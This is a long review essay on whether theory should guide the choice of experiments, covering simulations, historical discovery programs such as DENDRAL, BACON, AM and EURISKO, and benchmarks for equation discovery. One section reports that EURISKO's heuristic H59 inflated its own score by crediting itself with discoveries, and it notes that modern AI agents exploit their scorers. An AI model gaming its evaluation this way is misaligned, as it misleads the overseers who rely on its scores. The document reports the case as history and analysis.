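The theory-driven agents collected less varied data than the random ones, and their data became narrower as they learned. Confirmation-seeking agents were the extreme case, with observations that were the most typical of the ground truth and the least varied. They kept returning to a part of the world that was easy to describe, so their errors there were small. Novelty-seeking agents had the opposite problem, with the most varied and least typical observations. Random choice gave data that were varied and fairly typical.

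Across all the simulations, groups whose theories fit their own data better also tended to have more accurate theories (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.35), unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a closer fit goes with worse predictions. The relationship reversed only in comparisons between strategies. An agent could therefore reasonably use fit to compare two theories built on data collected in the same way. But a community that used fit to decide how to collect data would pick confirmation, the worst of the seven strategies.

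Dubova and colleagues then tested two situations in which random choice might do worse. One was the very beginning of learning, when seeking novelty might cover the world faster. In 4,191 further simulations, novelty and random choice did about equally well at first. Random choice was significantly ahead after 40 observations as measured by the group's best theory, and after 60 as measured by its average. This test left out the theory-driven strategies. The main simulations include them at 50 observations, but that comparison is not very informative because, in groups that do not share data, each agent's ten initial random experiments take up the first 50 to 100 observations.

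The other situation was a good starting theory. Dubova and colleagues trained each agent on 10, 50 or 100 random observations before it began to choose its own experiments. In 8,906 simulations, the amount of training made no detectable difference to the ranking. More training gives an agent a better starting theory, but that theory is an autoencoder with six hidden units, which can't describe the world exactly however much data it has seen.

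### Choosing experiments and generating hypotheses

All the agents build theories by training the same kind of network, and the strategies differ only in which data the network gets. In the terms used for search programs, the study varies the choice of tests and keeps the generator fixed. Because the random agents choose only their experiments at random, the study doesn't support generating *hypotheses* at random.

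In some kinds of research, choosing a hypothesis also means choosing an experiment. When a chemist screens a library, for example, the hypothesis "compound 4,012 works" already specifies what to test. The distinction between the two choices matters much more when a hypothesis is a general law that many experiments could test. A laboratory could then use theory to propose candidate laws and still choose its experimental conditions at random.

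Data selection can also affect the generator. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a language model proposes hypotheses after seeing five observations at a time from an existing dataset. When the model saw the observations that current hypotheses explained worst, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after 10 to 15 rounds. With random observations, accuracy kept improving. This resembles the falsification result, although no one was choosing experiments and the guided method did better at first.

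### Objections and replies

*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (Jessica, 2022) discussed the preprint on a statistics blog. Answering critics in the comments, Dubova wrote that all three authors had expected the falsification and disagreement strategies to perform best, but that they could not find any context in which a theory-guided strategy did better than random choice.

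One commenter described a real case of the same problem. Behavioural game theorists once disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for rational players, describes how people choose. Its supporters kept finding that it predicted well and sceptics that it predicted badly, because each camp picked games that suited its view. Testing the theory on randomly selected games could avoid this bias.

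Choosing experiments at random still requires a space of possible experiments, though, and Jessica points out that defining one already takes a theory of what matters. Another commenter added that real research has a potentially unlimited number of variables, most of them irrelevant. Dubova replied that scientists designing a particular experiment do seem to work with a limited set of variables, that theory may have supplied that set, and that the results are not evidence for or against using theory in this way. This is a significant concession, because the simulation gave every agent a suitable space.

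Critics also found the result unsurprising, because random sampling is generally a good way to estimate a distribution. The final score is the error on samples from the ground truth. A random agent sets one of 20 or 100 values at random and the ground truth determines the rest, so its data resemble the final test. Dubova and colleagues agree. They write that their main result is that learning about the ground truth requires observations that are as unbiased as possible, and they think scientists neglect this when they choose experiments.

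But another commenter objected that science aims at *useful* accuracy. If 1% of the compounds in a library work, the theory that none of them does is right 99% of the time but identifies no hits. The simulation rewards accuracy across the whole simulated world, while a drug search needs to find the few compounds that work. The two goals can conflict, as when Borg and colleagues chose tests to improve their model and usually found targets more slowly than random search did. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about hits per test.

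Scoring everyone on the whole world may also be unfair to specialists, as Dubova and colleagues acknowledge. In a later version of the model, *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tests each theory only on the region that its community studies. Agents still overestimated their theories in these 2,301 simulations, and they did so more when they preferred to copy colleagues whose theories seemed successful. However, the study mainly compared ways of copying theories, so it doesn't show whether choosing experiments to confirm a theory would still do worse than choosing them at random under this scoring.

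The simulated worlds are also simple in ways that may affect the results. They are smooth mixtures of bell curves, without causes and effects, and a commenter argued that real theories are useful mainly because they show which variables cause which. An experimenter with a good causal theory can know to hold a confounding variable fixed, which someone choosing experiments at random would do only by luck. Dubova agreed that the ground truth was oversimplified and hoped that others would build different models.

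The same commenter objected that the falsification strategy samples near an observation that the theory already explains badly, whereas a serious attempt to refute a theory might test an extreme case far from anything seen so far. Dubova answered that a graded measure of failure should help learning more than a strict true-or-false verdict. That is a fair defence of the grading, but it doesn't address sampling close to old observations, which by itself makes the data narrower.

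Finally, every experiment in the simulation is equally quick and easy to run. Dubova and colleagues note that theory-driven experiments may be easier or faster to perform, so they don't advise individual scientists to avoid them. A random experiment might need equipment the laboratory doesn't own. The Santa Fe Institute likewise reports Dubova's view that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

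Running the simulation more times would not answer these objections, because all 9,060 runs share the assumptions in dispute. The runs do establish that sensible-sounding strategies *can* fail even when all the evidence available to their users indicates that they are working, but not how often this happens in real laboratories. As the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest, that depends on the world being studied, so it helps to look at simulations of different worlds.

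### A second simulation, with models of human behaviour

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) replaced the bell curves with four established models from psychology. These describe how people categorise objects, choose between gambles, switch between tasks, and name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (the Stroop task). The simulated scientist starts with ten observations, adds ten more in each of 50 rounds, and fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting choices. Its score is the regression's prediction error over all permitted experimental conditions. Dubova is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check.

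Four strategies competed with random choice on each of the four tasks. Novelty did about as well as random choice every time. The other three strategies used the fitted model:

| Strategy | Condition it tests next | Better than random | Worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | Where the model is most unsure of the outcome | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model comparison | Where two versions of the model disagree most | 0 | 4 | 0 |
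| Falsification | Where a second program predicts the largest error | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Falsification cut the error by about 2% on the gambling task, but when the theory-based strategies raised the error, the increase was often larger. On the categorisation task, model comparison raised it by 39% and falsification by 25%. On task switching, both strategies produced worse models as they collected more data. Unlike the version in the earlier study, this falsification strategy searches the whole space for likely failures, so staying near old observations can't be the only reason that falsification tends to do worse than random choice.

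Musslick and colleagues also blame narrow sampling, and their plots of the chosen conditions support this. Their statistical evidence is less convincing. They report a correlation of 0.51 between a model's final error and the variance of the outcomes it was trained on, and take this to mean that variance helps, but a positive correlation would mean that error rose with variance. The correlation probably arises because the gambling and Stroop tasks had higher variance and higher error than the other two. The one winning strategy also collected outcomes with far less variance than random choice did.

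### When the truth lies outside the theory

In both simulations, the scientist's theory also comes from a family of theories that doesn't include the true one. A small autoencoder can't reproduce 30 clusters exactly, and a logistic regression can only approximate the psychological models. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it can make an otherwise very good method of choosing experiments perform badly.

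Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and a scientist is convinced that it is a straight line. A line's slope is best measured at its two ends, so the scientist experiments only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Without measurement noise, the fitted line is $y = x$, which passes through every observation, so the scientist sees an error of zero. Many random experiments would instead lead to $y = x - 1/6$, the best straight line for the whole range.

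Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a fitted theory in a way that shows what went wrong. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best theory in the family, and $\hat f$ the theory that the scientist arrives at. Averaged over the conditions in which people will use the theory,

$$E\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + E\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2E\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

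The first term on the right is the error that even the best straight line would make, which is 1/180 here. The second comes from the choice of data and is 1/36, five times as large. The third measures whether the two errors reinforce or offset each other, and is zero in this example. The scientist's total error is therefore six times that of the best line.

If the truth were a straight line and the measurements were noisy, the same design would be excellent, because experiments at the two ends would fix the slope as precisely as three times as many random ones. Dubova and colleagues similarly accept that active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose informative data, can beat random sampling. But they argue that it is fragile because it depends on accurate assumptions about the problem. In the talk *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, Dubova added that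 scientists try to follow different strategies from the ones that have succeeded in active learning.

Tang and colleagues propose a compromise selection rule that favours experiments that are informative, resemble the conditions in which the theory will be used, and have errors likely to offset the theory's own. In their tests, it did better than rules based on information alone, resemblance alone, or both.

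Current AI systems choose experiments by theory. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) keeps a changing set of hypotheses proposed by a language model and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most, much like the disagreement strategy above. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) picks the experiments that should reveal the most about which mechanism is at work. It provides the clearest evidence against a general preference for random choice. After 15 observations on the ChemBench benchmark, its error on held-out data was 31% of the error with random experiments under one statistical method (uncertainty range 13% to 70%) and 13% under another (6% to 29%). Both ranges are wide, but they lie well below 100%.

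One likely reason for the difference is that the system considers explicit mechanisms and can have the language model add new ones when the existing ones leave errors unexplained, so it is less likely to be stuck with a family of theories that excludes the truth. The budget was also much smaller than the hundreds of observations in the other simulations, which gives a narrow sample less time to cause errors and makes each well-chosen experiment more valuable.

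### Inherited theories in the wheel experiment

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes an experiment, published by another team in 2019, that shows the narrowing directly in people. Participants had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five trials and saw the settings and speeds from the previous person's last two trials. In half of the chains, participants could also pass on a written theory.

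Without written theories, the average speed rose from about 124 metres per hour at the end of the first person's trials to 146 at the end of the fifth person's, close to the maximum of about 154. Passing on theories made no clear difference to speed. *The Valley of Bad Theory* (johnswentworth, 2018) reported that the groups without theories did better, but a commenter corrected this using the paper.

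The theories did change what people tried. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, which affects its inertia, and on where its centre of mass starts. The 15 participants who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what moving the centre of mass could do. They understood inertia better than participants without a theory and the centre of mass worse. The reverse was true of the 17 who inherited a theory about the centre of mass. With only two variables, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a problem with dozens of variables, a theory that explains one could lead people to overlook many others.

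These groups are small, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. Their broader claim, that the wheels improved while understanding did not, is also in dispute. *Technical reasoning* notes that the original quiz offered a "no difference" answer that was always wrong, and that understanding did rise along the chains when the experiment was repeated with a new quiz.

The experiment also had no participants who chose settings at random. Even participants without an inherited theory had intuitions about wheels, and Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, as saying that learners "do not tinker at random". They tended to avoid settings that made the wheel slower. The experiment therefore compared people guided by their own intuitions with people who had also received someone else's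 theory. These theories were usually incomplete, and only 6 of the 56 participants who inherited one received a theory that covered both variables.

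## Case histories of discovery programs since the 1960s

The simulated scientists were compared with a random baseline on the same problem. The best-known discovery programs worked on real chemistry and mathematics, but usually without such a comparison. A single success shows that a method can solve at least one problem of its kind, and a single failure shows that it doesn't always work. Neither is enough to determine the yield, which depends on how many attempts failed and on what another method would have found with the same effort. The few comparisons that the builders ran are therefore more informative about yield than the famous results.

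### DENDRAL

DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted to identify compounds that a spacecraft might find on Mars. A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and records how common each fragment mass is. The chemist then works out which structure would break into those fragments.

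The program did this in three stages, which Lindsay and colleagues call plan, generate and test. The planner looked for telling patterns in the spectrum and turned them into two lists, one of substructures the molecule must contain and one of substructures it can't contain. The generator then produced every structure that satisfied both lists, using an algorithm proven to miss none and repeat none. In the last stage, a program called PREDICTOR simulated how each candidate would break up and compared the simulated spectrum with the real one.

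An early paper, *HEURISTIC DENDRAL* by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, follows 3-octanone (C₈H₁₆O) through the program. One planning rule describes ethyl ketones, in which a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen has a two-carbon chain on one side. Their mass spectra should have strong peaks at masses 57 and 72, and at 29 and 57 units below the mass of the whole molecule. 3-octanone has a mass of 128, so the last two peaks should be at 99 and 71. Its spectrum has all four, at between 31% and 80% of the height of the tallest peak. It has almost nothing at mass 58, which rules out methyl ketones. The planner therefore restricted the generator to ethyl ketones.

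| Knowledge used | Structures left for C₈H₁₆O |
|---|---|
| Valence only | 790 |
| Valence and rules about unstable structures | 698 |
| The above, with rules for reading the spectrum | 3 |

General chemical theory removed only 12% of the possible structures, while the specific rules about spectra reduced the remainder by a factor of 233, leaving three that included the correct one. This fits the knowledge principle, which holds that a system's performance comes mostly from specific knowledge.

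But the factor of 233 overstates what planning adds, because a program without a planner could still use the spectrum. It could generate all 698 structures, simulate a spectrum for each and keep the best match. If the knowledge is correct, both programs should find the same answer, and planning saves 695 simulations. Lindsay and colleagues advise using as much knowledge as possible at the planning stage, because it shortens the search most there.

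The theory of how molecules break up predicts a spectrum from a finished structure, but the DENDRAL project could not simply reverse it to get a structure from a spectrum. The program needed rules for that step to plan its search, and the project got its first ones by questioning experts. Encoding the chemical knowledge took thousands of hours. For a simulation that takes little computing time, that much work would be worthwhile only if the simulation ran very often.

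Planning also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a wrong planning rule acts as a hard constraint and removes the true structure from the list. Buchanan and colleagues warn that the program may bypass the correct structure. When it did, the chemists studied the output and the programmers changed the rules. The published successes therefore come partly from rules corrected after earlier failures, and they don't show how often the program would miss the answer for a new class of compounds.

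### The C₁₂H₁₄O session

In CONGEN, a later program, the chemist supplied the constraints by hand. Lindsay and colleagues print a session for an invented problem with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O. The chemist knows that the molecule contains a ring of five carbon atoms, one of which has a double bond to oxygen, and that the carbons next to that one carry three hydrogens in total. The molecule also has two carbon-carbon double bonds outside this group, whose carbons carry four hydrogens in total. Other constraints forbid methyl groups, rings of three or four atoms, and double bonds that alternate with single ones.

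CONGEN first treats the five-membered ring and each of the two double bonds as single building blocks. That leaves three carbon atoms, and the program finds 18 permitted ways to connect the blocks and atoms. It then replaces the ring block with its actual atoms. The ring can often be attached in more than one way, so the 18 arrangements become 29 after the program discards any that break a rule. Expanding the double bonds in the same way gives 47 complete structures.

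These 47 are all the structures that fit the chemist's evidence. If the evidence is right, the true structure is among them, but the chemist still has to identify it. Lindsay and colleagues think the program makes an important contribution only within "a rather small window", when it leaves between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have solved the problem without the program, and with a thousand or more, the problem remains practically unsolved.

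The project also used CONGEN's exhaustive generator to check the work of human chemists. In an informal study of about a dozen published papers, the program often found other structures that satisfied the published constraints. Later experiments confirmed the chemist's structure in all but one case, where the chemist agreed that a few of the alternatives might be correct. Most of the program's additional hypotheses were therefore false, even though they fit the stated evidence. The chemists had probably used knowledge that they had not written down.

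### Gray's critique of DENDRAL

In *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, N. A. B. Gray, a co-author of several of the DENDRAL project's later papers, disputed the project's reputation. CONGEN, one of its programs, was available over a computer network for years, but an attempt to trace its use found only about eight applications that cited it. Lindsay and colleagues report a few dozen applications by the Stanford group, but agree that the programs had little effect on how chemists work.

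Gray's explanation is that chemists seldom have the problem DENDRAL solves. A graduate student in natural products spends most of the time isolating compounds and recognising known ones, and finds perhaps three or four new ones a year. Working out their structures is the enjoyable part, and the student can usually do it by hand because a compound's biochemical origin narrows the possibilities. Even with a ranked list of candidates, the chemist still needs X-ray crystallography or another direct method to prove the structure.

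Gray also objects to the comparisons that made DENDRAL look better than trained chemists. In one, graduate students had to identify a compound from its formula and mass spectrum alone. Chemists normally also know where a sample came from and how it was isolated, so the students lacked the prior knowledge that chemists rely on most.

Gray also criticized Meta-DENDRAL, a companion program that searched compounds with known structures and spectra for new rules about how molecules break up. According to Gray, it never derived new knowledge. It selected rules with broad support among the example compounds, all of which belonged to one chemical class. These rules were true and passed the program's test, but they were of little use because a rule that holds for nearly every member of a class can't help a chemist decide which member a sample is.

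Gray considers structure generators the most valuable programs for chemists, and he says they contain essentially no artificial intelligence. They enumerate every structure that a chemist's constraints allow. If he is right, the most useful arrangement was for people to supply the knowledge and the machine to search exhaustively. Theory still guides such a search, but no one has to encode it in advance.

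### BACON

BACON, which Pat Langley developed with Herbert Simon and others from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its basic rules contained no physics. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON proposed that as a law. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. It then added the result to the table as a new column and applied the rules again.

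Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance $D$ from the sun to the time $P$ that it takes to complete an orbit. With three imaginary planets and convenient units, the search goes like this:

| $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON found Kepler's third law by calculating three new columns from each planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and its orbital period, $P$. $D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program calculates $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. Because $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, the program multiplies them and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

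The rules work, but they make little difference because the search space is so small. If the exponents can't exceed 3, there are only 14 ways to combine $D$ and $P$, counting an expression, its powers and its reciprocal as one. Trying them in random order would take between 7 and 8 attempts on average. The guided search saves four or five calculations, each almost instant on a computer.

Most of the useful knowledge was already in the table given to BACON. Its builders knew Kepler's third law when they selected the data, so they could supply a suitable set of rules and the right columns, distance and orbital period, while leaving out the planets' brightness, colour and number of moons. Kepler also needed the distances, which astronomers had to work out from the planets' positions in the sky.

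Rediscovery also provides little evidence about false positives, because a program given only tables that contain a simple law has no chance to report a law where there is none. To estimate the program's yield on new problems, an experimenter would also have to supply tables with irrelevant columns and tables without any law, and count what it accepted. BACON's successes, which also included Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric circuits, show that a few general rules can recover famous equations from well-chosen data.

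Douglas Lenat, who built the next two programs, recognised part of this problem. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), he notes that BACON and his own program AM both assumed that rules for noticing patterns need no knowledge of the subject. He writes that this had worked so far but was still only an assumption. He adds that a program that experiments in a simulation of Newtonian physics can rediscover Newton's mechanics, perhaps in another form, but can't get beyond it, because nothing else is true in the simulation.

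### AM's agenda and its interestingness scores

AM, which Lenat completed in 1976, searched for new mathematical concepts and conjectures but could not prove anything. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), the program started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a form with 25 kinds of entry, such as definitions, examples, generalisations and a numerical worth. AM's only activity was filling in blank entries, which sometimes led it to create new concepts with blank entries of their own.

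The program chose what to do next from an *agenda*, a list of possible tasks, such as "fill in examples of primes", each with reasons for doing it. It combined a task's reasons into a rating, carried out the task with the highest rating, and gave better-supported tasks more time. The tasks and reasons came from heuristics. One heuristic, for example, was that if a concept has very few examples, a more general version might be more interesting.

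In one recorded run, AM had just defined the divisors of a number. It applied a heuristic for examining extreme cases and collected numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, and many with two. All the numbers it found with three divisors were perfect squares. It took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. Because the connection seemed unlikely to be coincidental, AM raised the *interestingness* rating of the concepts involved. Lenat then typed in the name "Primes" for the numbers with two divisors.

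A concept scores higher on interestingness for having unexpected connections, links to concepts that already have high ratings, and a suitable number of examples. These are reasonable signs of a fruitful concept, but they are also the preferences of Lenat, who wrote the heuristics. Unlike a laboratory measurement, the score therefore reflects how closely a concept resembles what he expected good mathematics to look like.

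In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 concepts that were new to it, half of them well known to mathematicians. It arrived at natural numbers and arithmetic, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM then looked at the opposite extreme from primes, numbers with very many divisors, which led to a result that Lenat considers new. The rest of its recognisable output was rediscovery, with the weaknesses described for BACON.

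Lenat measured how much the agenda helped by having AM alternate between its highest-rated task and one picked at random from the agenda. This slowed AM by a factor of 2, which is what one would expect if the random tasks, half of the total, contributed nothing, so the result suggests that the ratings were valuable. Lenat presents the effect as small, although the program no longer looked like a rational researcher. The experiment doesn't compare AM with brute force, because heuristics had already judged every task on the agenda worth proposing.

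### Why AM's output declined

As AM ran, its new concepts grew further from the ones it had started with, and its heuristics became less effective. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and its progress in number theory stopped. Lenat blamed the fixed set of heuristics, since AM could not invent new ones suited to the concepts it created.

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published accounts of AM left its techniques too obscure to explain its impressive performance. They compared the general description in Lenat's thesis with the detailed rules and found places where the two did not match. AM's results are evidence for the method Lenat described only if that method produced them.

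AM's most important step illustrates the concern. The program had generalised the equality of two lists into the relation "has the same length as". A heuristic called CANONIZE then searched for a way to make any two lists of the same length identical, and found that it could replace every element with the symbol T. A list of three objects, for example, becomes T, T, T. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM developed all of its number theory from them.

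Ken Haase, who rebuilt Lenat's programs at MIT, examined AM's CANONIZE heuristic in two papers called *Discovery Systems*. Haase (1987) found that AM used CANONIZE only once. The heuristic recognised a handful of fixed ways to alter a list and could do nothing further with the concept it had produced. Lenat had written that it would not be fair to give AM guidance that could help in only one situation. CANONIZE was general in form, but in practice it came close to being that kind of guidance. Haase also points out that Lenat supplied the connection between lists of Ts and numbers when he chose the concept's name.

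In the earlier paper, Haase (1986) estimates how hard AM's discoveries were. Multiplication was one step away from the definitions AM started with, and the divisors of a number were five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both, though it could have taken a long time. If 50 changes were possible at every step, there would be about 300 million five-step sequences. Haase gives AM more credit for identifying primes as interesting and building later concepts from them, because an exhaustive search would have produced primes without singling them out.

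Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* replied to Ritchie and Hanna with a new explanation of AM's success, which emphasised how the program represented its concepts. AM stored each definition as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering the code. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

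The designers of Lisp based it on mathematics, so simple mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and small changes to a short definition often give another meaningful one. AM was searching through small Lisp programs, and an unusually large share of these were good mathematics. The choice of representation therefore gave AM a high base rate of good results before it applied any heuristics. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, random-looking changes to them became much less likely to make sense. This explains the decline in AM's discoveries at least as well as a shortage of heuristics does.

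Lenat came close to testing this explanation when he tried to use AM's methods to produce new heuristics. He had also written the existing ones in Lisp, but as blocks of code that were often more than a page long, and the results were almost always useless. Over several years, he divided the heuristics into many small, labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that a large share of the heuristics produced by the same operations were then useful. This supports the explanation better than AM's successes do, because the representation changed while the operations stayed the same. However, Lenat gives no hit rates for the two versions, and he judged usefulness himself.

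If Lenat and Brown's explanation is right, much of the power that seemed to come from AM's few hundred rules about where to look actually came from prior knowledge that nobody had deliberately put in. AM had this knowledge because it was written in the standard programming language for AI research.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, AM's successor, treated its heuristics as concepts that it could examine, change and create. Each had a worth between 0 and 1,000 that rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. Lenat applied the program to subjects including mathematics, chip design and games.

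EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller. Each player had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet, under rules that filled about 200 pages. A ship had some 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. EURISKO began with a conventional fleet and changed it at random, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided further changes. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules.

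Most players entered about 20 large, fairly agile ships with one huge weapon each. EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat suggests that human players relied on ideas that work in real life, while the program lacked common sense and so had few preconceptions about a good fleet. The game's designers had also concluded from their own mathematical model that about 20 huge ships would be best. Prior knowledge seems to have misled people here. But a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so EURISKO was not the only entrant to abandon the usual design.

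We can't tell from the tournament how much EURISKO achieved by itself. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through its results, removing heuristics he considered wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credits himself with 60% of the victory and the program with 40%, and says neither could have won alone. Nobody entered a comparison fleet that Lenat had designed using random search and the same amount of computing.

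Many of the finds were also loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit would reduce the crew to 100 and have no effect. This was a good way to win a game, which was Lenat's aim, but it would be worthless as a hypothesis about naval design. Lenat acknowledges that most of the finds concerned details of the rules and not real warfare.

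EURISKO's results in other subjects varied widely. In about 500 hours of elementary mathematics, it considered 1,000 concepts and found 200 that Lenat also judged interesting, but it found no powerful new heuristics. In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, a hundredth of the rate in mathematics, yet Lenat considers this one of the program's two most successful applications. The finds in mathematics were worth less because mathematicians had already explored the elementary concepts thoroughly, while three-dimensional chips were new.

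EURISKO also provides a direct comparison between random and guided search. In a simulation of biological evolution, Lenat let imaginary animals compete and changed the winners' offspring. He reports, without giving figures, that the animals hardly improved when the changes were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the changes. One such heuristic might link thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat, so that an offspring received both. The program had learned these heuristics from earlier generations of the same simulation, so the comparison is better evidence for learning during a search than for prior knowledge.

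### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule they could not see what was so good about it. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 is a very pure example of a degenerate hypothesis. A heuristic's worth was supposed to measure how much it contributed to discoveries, but the program calculated it from a record that the heuristics could edit. H59 got the highest score by editing that record, without having to discover anything. Present-day AI agents also exploit their scorers, though usually in more complicated ways.

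The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally made a small part of the program inaccessible to them. More or better prior knowledge about mathematics would not have helped, since H59 contained no mathematical claim for it to contradict. The case shows that a search can find this kind of exploit without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how common such exploits were, because people noticed H59 only after its score became suspiciously high, and a rule that took credit for one discovery in ten might have escaped attention.

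One of EURISKO's heuristics was to treat every heuristic the program had created as bad and delete it. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that the program deleted.

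## Benchmark experiments on equations, programs and generated hypotheses

Benchmarks provide the comparison that most of the case histories lacked. Their builders know the right answers, so they can count how many a program finds and how many wrong ones it accepts. They can also change the program's prior knowledge without changing the problem, for example by withholding the literature or reversing a familiar fact. But the builders choose the problems, which may happen to suit the knowledge being tested.

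### Units, symmetry and separability in AI Feynman

Finding the formula behind a table of numbers is now usually called *symbolic regression*. BACON attempted it with a few general rules. An exhaustive search tries every formula in order of length. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, there are $s^n$ strings of length $n$, so the search quickly becomes impractical for long formulas.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, shrank this space by using properties that formulas in physics often have. One is that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Consider the momentum of a fast particle:

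$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

This takes 14 symbols in the program's notation. With 3 variables and, say, 12 symbols for operations and constants, there are up to $15^{14}$ strings of that length, or about 29 quadrillion. But the units imply that $p/mc$ can depend only on the ratio $u = v/c$. The formula is then $u/\sqrt{1-u^2}$, which takes 8 symbols. With one variable and the same 12 other symbols, there are up to $13^8$ strings, or about 820 million. At a million strings per second, going through them takes about 14 minutes instead of about 900 years.

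Newton's law of gravitation shows how the other properties help. The force between two bodies depends on nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program uses their units to reduce these to six ratios. It then finds that moving both bodies the same distance along the $y$ axis doesn't change the force, so only the difference between their $y$ coordinates matters. The same holds for $z$, which leaves four variables. Finally, it finds that the formula is *separable*, because the ratio of the masses multiplies an expression that contains only the positions. The program can solve these two parts separately by fitting polynomials, without an exhaustive search.

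The program treats the units as a hard constraint, but it treats symmetry and separability as guesses and checks them for each new problem. It trains a neural network on the data and uses it to estimate values that the table doesn't contain. If shifting two variables together changes the estimate by no more than about seven times the network's usual error, the program accepts the symmetry. A wrong guess therefore wastes only computing time unless it passes the check by mistake, whereas DENDRAL's planning rules had no such check.

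AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures*, a physics textbook, whereas Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection, found 71. On a harder set, AI Feynman found 90% of the equations and Eureqa found 15%. Both tests compared whole programs, so they didn't measure how much each property contributed. Both sets come from physics, where the properties are common. The neural network also had 100,000 data points for each equation, far more than most experiments provide.

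### Language models and remembered equations

Language models can supply more specific knowledge. A model told that one column is a concentration and another a reaction rate can propose the rate laws that chemists normally use. But it may only be recalling the benchmark's equations. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on the 100 Feynman equations. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall more than gradual discovery.

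They built their own benchmark to make recall harder. In 111 of its 239 problems, they rearranged a textbook equation to solve for a different variable, as one might solve a force equation for one of the masses. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might contain the usual term $-kA^2$ for a concentration $A$, plus an unfamiliar term such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$. With 1,000 model calls per problem, the best results had the correct form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the partly invented ones. The models were GPT-4o-mini and others of similar strength, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

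Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge on its own, by giving them the description of each problem but no data. The models found 2% to 7% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the others. The figure for rearranged equations is partly a result of the benchmark's design, because the builders had already removed those that a language model could find without data.

*L2G-SR* (2026) compares direct prompting of a small model with LLM-SR, a method that repeatedly revises the model's proposals to fit the data, on the same benchmark. The results show where search helps beyond prior knowledge. Each entry is the share of problems on which the formula's predictions were accurate to within 1%.

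| Problems | Direct prompting | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged textbook equations | 34% | 34% |
| Partly invented: materials | 24% | 60% |
| Partly invented: chemistry | 3% | 17% |
| Partly invented: biology | 4% | 13% |
| Partly invented: physics | 0% | 7% |

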